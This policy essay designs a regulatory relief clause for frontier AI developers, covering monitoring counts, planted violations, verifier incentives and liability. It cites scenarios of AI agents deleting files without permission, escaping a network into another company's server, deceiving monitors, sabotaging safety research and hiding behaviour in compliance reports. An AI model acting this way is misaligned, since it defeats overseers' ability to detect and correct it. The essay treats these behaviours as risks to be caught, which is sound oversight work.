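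An opposing objection is that some process rules produce paperwork but no evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned over the company's approach to safety. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's view that reform has to go beyond specific rules or new laws and change the companies' culture. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that determined people can game any set of rules, so laws and commitments will fail without a strong safety culture. Mowshowitz still wants rules and laws as well. But if rules that companies game produce little evidence, regulators would lose little by relaxing them.

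Individual rules often give a regulator little useful information. A regulator learns almost nothing when a developer rewrites its framework every year without changing the substance, and only slightly more from a full outside assessment of a small model that scores below its predecessor on every dangerous ability. But without incident reports, stored transcripts and outside access, nobody could judge whether the developer's results were good. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, and it was possible only because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

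### Frequent harms and catastrophic ones

Suppose a regulator wants to know that a coding agent deletes a user's files without permission in fewer than one task in 100,000. By the 3/n bound, 300,000 tasks without an unauthorized deletion would be enough. If the developer's monitor catches only 80 percent of these deletions, a rate staff can measure by planting some, the number rises to 375,000. An agent that handles a million tasks a day would complete that many in nine hours. The developer could repeat the measurement for every new model instead of assuming that the last result still applied.

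Now suppose the failure is a catastrophe, and the regulator sets a limit of one in a billion tasks. Showing that an agent meets this limit takes three billion tasks without a catastrophe. At a million tasks a day, that is more than eight years, and the developer will have replaced the model many times by then. The limit is also far too lax, because an agent that just met it would cause a catastrophe about every three years at that rate.

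ETOPS gets around a similar obstacle by counting single-engine shutdowns and multiplying each engine's chance of failure to estimate the chance that both fail. Anthropic uses broadly similar reasoning when it argues that a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, a harmful attempt and a failure of the company's safeguards. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned and a 5 percent chance that such a model could get past the monitoring. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 2,000. But a model that is good at hiding its aims would probably pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors. If it had a 50 percent chance of evading them, the chance of both would be one in 200. The independence assumption also failed for the Trent engines, but engineers could find out why by examining a cracked blade.

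The table applies the five premises to both kinds of harm.

| Premise | Frequent, limited harm, such as deleted files | Catastrophe, such as sabotaged safety research or help with a novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The results measure the danger | Yes, if the regulator counts the harm itself | No, because nobody has measured how warning signs relate to the disaster |
| Test results hold in use | Roughly, and data from real use can correct them | Unknown, because there is no record of real cases to compare |
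| Results carry over to the next model | Not needed, since a new count takes hours or days | No, as long as the low risk depends on limited abilities |
| Somebody notices in time | Usually, though some users suffer first | Not reliably, since recent warning signs took from two to seven months to surface |
| Relaxing the rules keeps the evidence | Yes, if the count continues | Only for rules that produce no evidence, because judgements of the risk depend on monitoring and outside access |

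The left-hand column describes roughly the conditions under which a factory's customer moves a supplier to reduced inspection, and a regulator could responsibly do the same for a developer. Developers would still need oversight, because users bear the frequent harms while the count builds up, and a developer has to want to find those harms.

But the same rules often guard against both kinds of harm. Monitoring that catches an agent deleting files also catches one working around a restriction, which may be the only early sign of something much worse. A developer that earned lighter monitoring through a good record on deleted files would also be watched less closely for sabotage, even though that record is no evidence about sabotage.

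## Writing a relief clause for frontier AI developers

A regulator can safely lighten a rule for a frontier developer only if the rule does little to reveal a coming catastrophe. Suppose a law imposes the same process rules on every large developer. An outside verifier must run a full set of safety tests on each model and each update, which takes 30 days. The developer must then publish a complete risk report and wait another 30 days before release. Auditors check four times a year that it follows its safety framework. The regulator wants a clause that lightens these rules for developers with good results. The figures in the clause and the two developers that use it are imaginary.

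### Which rules to lighten

| Rule | Without relief | With relief |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of an update | Full set, 30 days | Short set, 5 days |
| Risk report | Complete report on every update | Changes since the last complete report |
| Audits | Four a year | Two a year |
| Wait between report and release | 30 days | 7 days |
| Incident reports, outside access, stored transcripts, monitoring and security of model weights | Required | Required |

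A regulator loses little by accepting a shorter report on a small update, but it would lose much more by giving up incident reports or outside access, which it needs to judge whether the developer still deserves relief. Security requirements for the weights also stay, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. A record without known thefts is therefore weak evidence of good security, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

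The waiting period is the hardest part of the clause to set. It gives outsiders time to examine an update and allows time for problems with earlier models to come to light. The clause shortens only the wait before release. It would not shorten a wait like the one Dario Amodei has suggested before a company uses a powerful model to build a successor, because a record of ordinary use does not show how a model will behave in that work.

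### What earns relief

A developer must meet three conditions in the same quarter.

- **Ability:** The model must score below fixed thresholds for help with weapons, hacking and automated research. If the uncertainty interval around a score includes the threshold, the model fails. The verifier runs these tests before the company starts using the model internally.
- **Conduct:** Agents built on the model must break their instructions or permissions in fewer than ten tasks per million. The verifier counts violations in a random sample of a million tasks, drawn from customer use, internal use and tests, so the developer cannot choose the denominator.
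- **Monitoring:** The verifier secretly plants 200 violations in the logs, and the developer's own monitoring must flag at least 180 within 72 hours.

The planted violations also show how often the verifier misses a violation. If it misses 5 percent, a million tasks count as 950,000. With four violations in the sample, the 95 percent upper bound is about 9.6 per million and the developer passes; with five, it is 11.1 and the developer fails. A developer whose true rate is 2.5 per million passes in about 91 percent of quarters, and one exactly at the limit passes in about 4 percent.

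A fixed exam would be simpler. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese performance standard for AI under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The test banks need at least 500 questions of each kind. The standard suits common harms such as illegal content. But developers can train models to pass the exam, and a model that answers one forbidden question in 20 could still pass.

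### Whose relief it is, and when it expires

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly. Relief tied to one exact set of weights would lapse too soon to be useful. Ball concludes that governments should regulate the company, including its internal models and research practices, instead of the individual model.

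That is a good argument about whom to regulate, but a company's record on old models is poor evidence about a much stronger new one. The clause therefore gives relief to one model and to later versions of it that pass the ability tests again. Serious failures count against the whole company, because its models share staff, monitoring and test environments. ETOPS treats approvals and defects in much the same way.

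Relief lasts six months and ends sooner if a version crosses an ability threshold. It also lapses if the verifier has not finished the next count on time. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would instead let a developer release a model without penalty if government evaluators miss their deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint, calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". A developer that lost relief through the verifier's delay would reasonably complain, but it would only return to the ordinary rules, and it would have a strong reason to help the verifier finish.

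### Which precursors end it at once

The clause has to name events precisely. Khan notes that Congress ordered companies to report serious cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later officials still had no settled definition of one. Relief ends for all of a company's models on the day the regulator learns that:

- a model has entered a computer system without the owner's permission, even during a test and even if it did no damage
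- a model has disabled or deceived its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this
- somebody has obtained model weights without permission
- the developer has trained a model on its written reasoning, or loosened a risk threshold without publishing the change
- the developer has filed a false incident report, or reported more than 72 hours after its staff knew.

For the first three, the developer can regain relief by passing two quarterly counts after the verifier confirms a fix. Suppose that usually takes nine months. If the penalty for hiding an incident were 15 months without relief, a developer would expect to lose relief for less time by hiding it unless the chance of exposure were above 60 percent (9 ÷ 15). The clause therefore bars a developer from relief for five years if it hides an incident, which lowers that threshold to 15 percent. Five years may still not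 deter managers who expect the race to be over in two, so the law would need fines as well.

### Two developers over one year

Larch and Merrow each release a new model in January and handle about a million agent tasks a day. The table gives the upper bound on each violation rate, per million tasks, in brackets.

| Months | Larch | Merrow |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 2 violations (6.6), 188 planted cases flagged | 1 violation (5.0), 191 planted cases flagged |
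| April to June | Relief starts. 3 violations (8.2), two updates released | Relief starts. 2 violations (6.6), two updates released |
| July to September | 1 violation (5.0). A new model crosses the hacking threshold and goes through the full rules | On 5 July Merrow reports a break-in by one of its agents, and relief ends |
| October to December | Relief renewed for the January model. 4 violations (9.6) | Fix confirmed in September. 2 violations (6.6) under the full rules |

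Larch earns relief in April and keeps it for the rest of the year, though its four violations in the last quarter are the most the conduct test allows. Its stronger model gets no relief, which is how the clause should work. Merrow can regain relief the following April if it passes another count.

Merrow had the better record in both quarters before it lost relief. On 12 May, during an internal security test, its agent escaped through a badly configured network and logged into another company's server. Merrow's staff found this on 3 July and reported it two days later. The verifier's random count had only about a 1 percent chance of including the task, because it sampled one million of the quarter's 90 million tasks.

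### Where relief ends too late

Merrow submitted updates for testing on 21 May and 16 June. With relief, each took 12 days, and customers had them on 2 June and 28 June. Under the full rules each would have taken 60 days, so both would still have been waiting when the news arrived on 5 July, and the regulator would have stopped them.

The clause can limit the damage by requiring full testing of every update released since the incident and restricting each update's use until it passes, but it cannot undo what those updates did in the meantime. Real incidents have gone undiscovered for longer than Merrow's. The break-in during Anthropic's January 2026 security test came to light in August. Under this clause, a developer with a similar undiscovered incident could have earned relief in April and kept it for four months.

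Counting events in random samples also needs to be paired with a search for rare, serious ones, like Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts. Neither would reliably catch an agent that quietly spoiled a safety experiment. If a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, there is no earlier incident to trigger the end of its relief. The ability thresholds are then the only protection, and they work only if the tests measure the right ability.

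### Three published designs

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. They first proposed this for AI in 2019. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. In their biological weapons example, specialist firms would test a model by trying to get dangerous help from it. To keep its licence, a firm would have to test well enough to justify "high confidence" that the model was not vulnerable. An expert group would decide what counted as high confidence and could add numerical measures later.

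Under Ball's voluntary plan, a private body would certify a developer against its own published standards and audit it once a year. In return, the developer could not be sued over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a model that escaped during internal use. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

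Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) is also voluntary but requires more detail from verifiers. An applicant for a verifier's licence must define an acceptable level of each risk and propose metrics, target levels and the data behind them. A verified developer gets a rebuttable presumption against liability, so a court assumes it is not liable unless the injured person shows otherwise. track.mn's *SF4636* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to a Senate committee on 23 March. Minnesota House of Representatives minutes show that a committee laid over the companion bill after hearing from Fathom.

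| Design | Who must take part | Who sets the target | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Every covered company | Government | A choice of regulator |
| Ball's private governance | Volunteers | The private body | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| Minnesota's bill | Volunteers | The verifier, with state approval | A presumption against liability |
| The illustrative clause | Every covered company, though relief is optional | Government | Shorter tests, reports and waits |

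Minnesota's requirement for metrics and target levels is the best idea in the three, because somebody must set a number before a dispute arises. But the bill weakens this requirement by letting a verifier change its benchmarks and audit methods as soon as it notifies the state, which then has six months to object. A verifier could use an easier test throughout those six months.

The state must also revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified causes material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent, although it may first let the verifier fix the problem. This seems too strict for common harms, since an acceptable level of risk above zero implies that some harm will happen, and it comes too late for catastrophes. Naming precursors, as the illustrative clause does, would avoid both problems.

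### Who pays the verifier

Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman defend independent verification in Fortune (2026) by noting that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem could fly. Yet Boeing paid many of the people who certified its aircraft. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly objects to verifiers that developers would choose and pay.

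The best evidence for that complaint comes from car emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in a market where leniency was illegal. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Some other difference between the areas could explain part of this association, but the pattern fits New Zealand's experience with private building certifiers.

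Defenders of verifiers have three replies. Hadfield and Freedman stress in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that verifiers design and run the tests, and that government can take away their licences. Hadfield and Clark add that rivals would have reason to expose a lax competitor. Ball would remove legal protection from every client of a verifier that lost its licence, so careful developers would avoid lenient verifiers.

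Ball's penalty is clever, but he calls it "a blunt instrument", and an official might hesitate to use it against a verifier serving three of the largest AI companies. The market may also be too small for rival verifiers to discipline one another. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not sustain competing regulators, and Khan counts roughly five frontier labs.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Industrial plants there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck a random sample of their work. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent and firms polluted less, according to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes.

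The relief clause could copy all three changes. The regulator would charge every large developer a levy, assign the verifiers and have a second team reread part of each log sample. Rereading works for a count of violations, much as it does for a pollution reading, but less well for a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, because two honest teams may disagree. Khan suggests that, with so few developers, government staff could do the assessments instead, which would also avoid building a new industry. That would be simpler if the government could hire enough experts.

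AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It also notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. An insurer's loss is also capped at the policy limit, so it has little reason to worry about catastrophic losses above it. Insurance could add a useful check on ordinary harms, but it is a poor substitute for the verifier.

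### Incumbents and victims

Any scheme that requires evidence favours firms that already have it. Khan describes audits and tests before release as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that voluntary certification would instead spare small developers from conflicting state laws that they lack the lawyers to follow. The relief clause also favours large developers. A developer handling 3,000 tasks a day would need about 105 days without a single violation to pass the conduct test, whereas Larch handles enough tasks in a day to fill its sample. The regulator could let small developers combine evidence from several quarters, but they would then have to update their models less often or rely on evidence about old versions.

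Ball defends legal protection by comparing AI to the telephone network, whose owners are not liable when a customer commits fraud. He also argues that juries without expertise would end up setting safety standards, and that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort lawsuits. Unlike telephone companies, though, AI developers train their products to give advice. An injured person would also lose a claim even if the verifier had been wrong about the model, unless the developer's conduct fell under one of Ball's exceptions.

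A rebuttable presumption is fairer because the victim can still win by proving carelessness, although the proof may require documents that only the developer has. Hadfield and Freedman report that a bill in Ohio takes this approach. Ball himself suggests that full protection could stop at a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports Ball's general vision but sees limits to it where AI development becomes a matter of national security. A company that builds models mainly for itself or the government would also have little use for protection from lawsuits over its customers' conduct.

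The relief clause does not change liability. A developer would spend less time on process rules, but an injured person would keep the same right to sue.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) objects that checking whole systems is an indirect way to prevent the misuse of specific capabilities, and that it blurs the line between public policy and private contracts. The first objection has some merit, and Minnesota's bill addresses it by licensing verifiers for particular risks. The second is a good reason for the government to set the target itself, as it does in the clause.

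### If compliance becomes cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will soon do much of the work that regulation requires, such as running tests, compiling reports and corresponding with regulators. The paper also lists requirements that AI cannot make cheap to meet, including physical security, tests that need human participants and fixed waiting periods.

In the illustration, relief saves 48 days on each update, and 23 of them come from the shorter wait. If automation cut the full tests from 30 days to three and the short tests from five days to one, relief would save 25 days, and 23 of them would still come from the shorter wait. Developers would then want relief almost entirely for the shorter wait, which is the concession that let Merrow release two updates too early. A regulator could keep the full tests and reports for everybody with little added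 burden. It would have much less reason to offer relief unless it had better evidence that a seven-day wait was long enough.

The paper proposes two uses of automation in the law. A safety rule could take effect only once an automated tool can apply it cheaply and accurately, for example at no more than $10,000 per model and with error rates of at most 1 percent. This protects small firms, but the paper notes that a dangerous model could arrive before the tool does. Regulators could also inspect a firm less often if it properly uses an approved tool. That would reward the firm for its procedures, as OSHA's VPP partly did, and the regulator would still need a random count to know whether the tool worked.

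Automated checks carry a further risk if a developer runs them with its own models. A model that hides its behaviour from its developer might also hide it in the compliance report, and a related model might miss the same problems. The verifier should therefore run the checks itself, with a model from a different developer.
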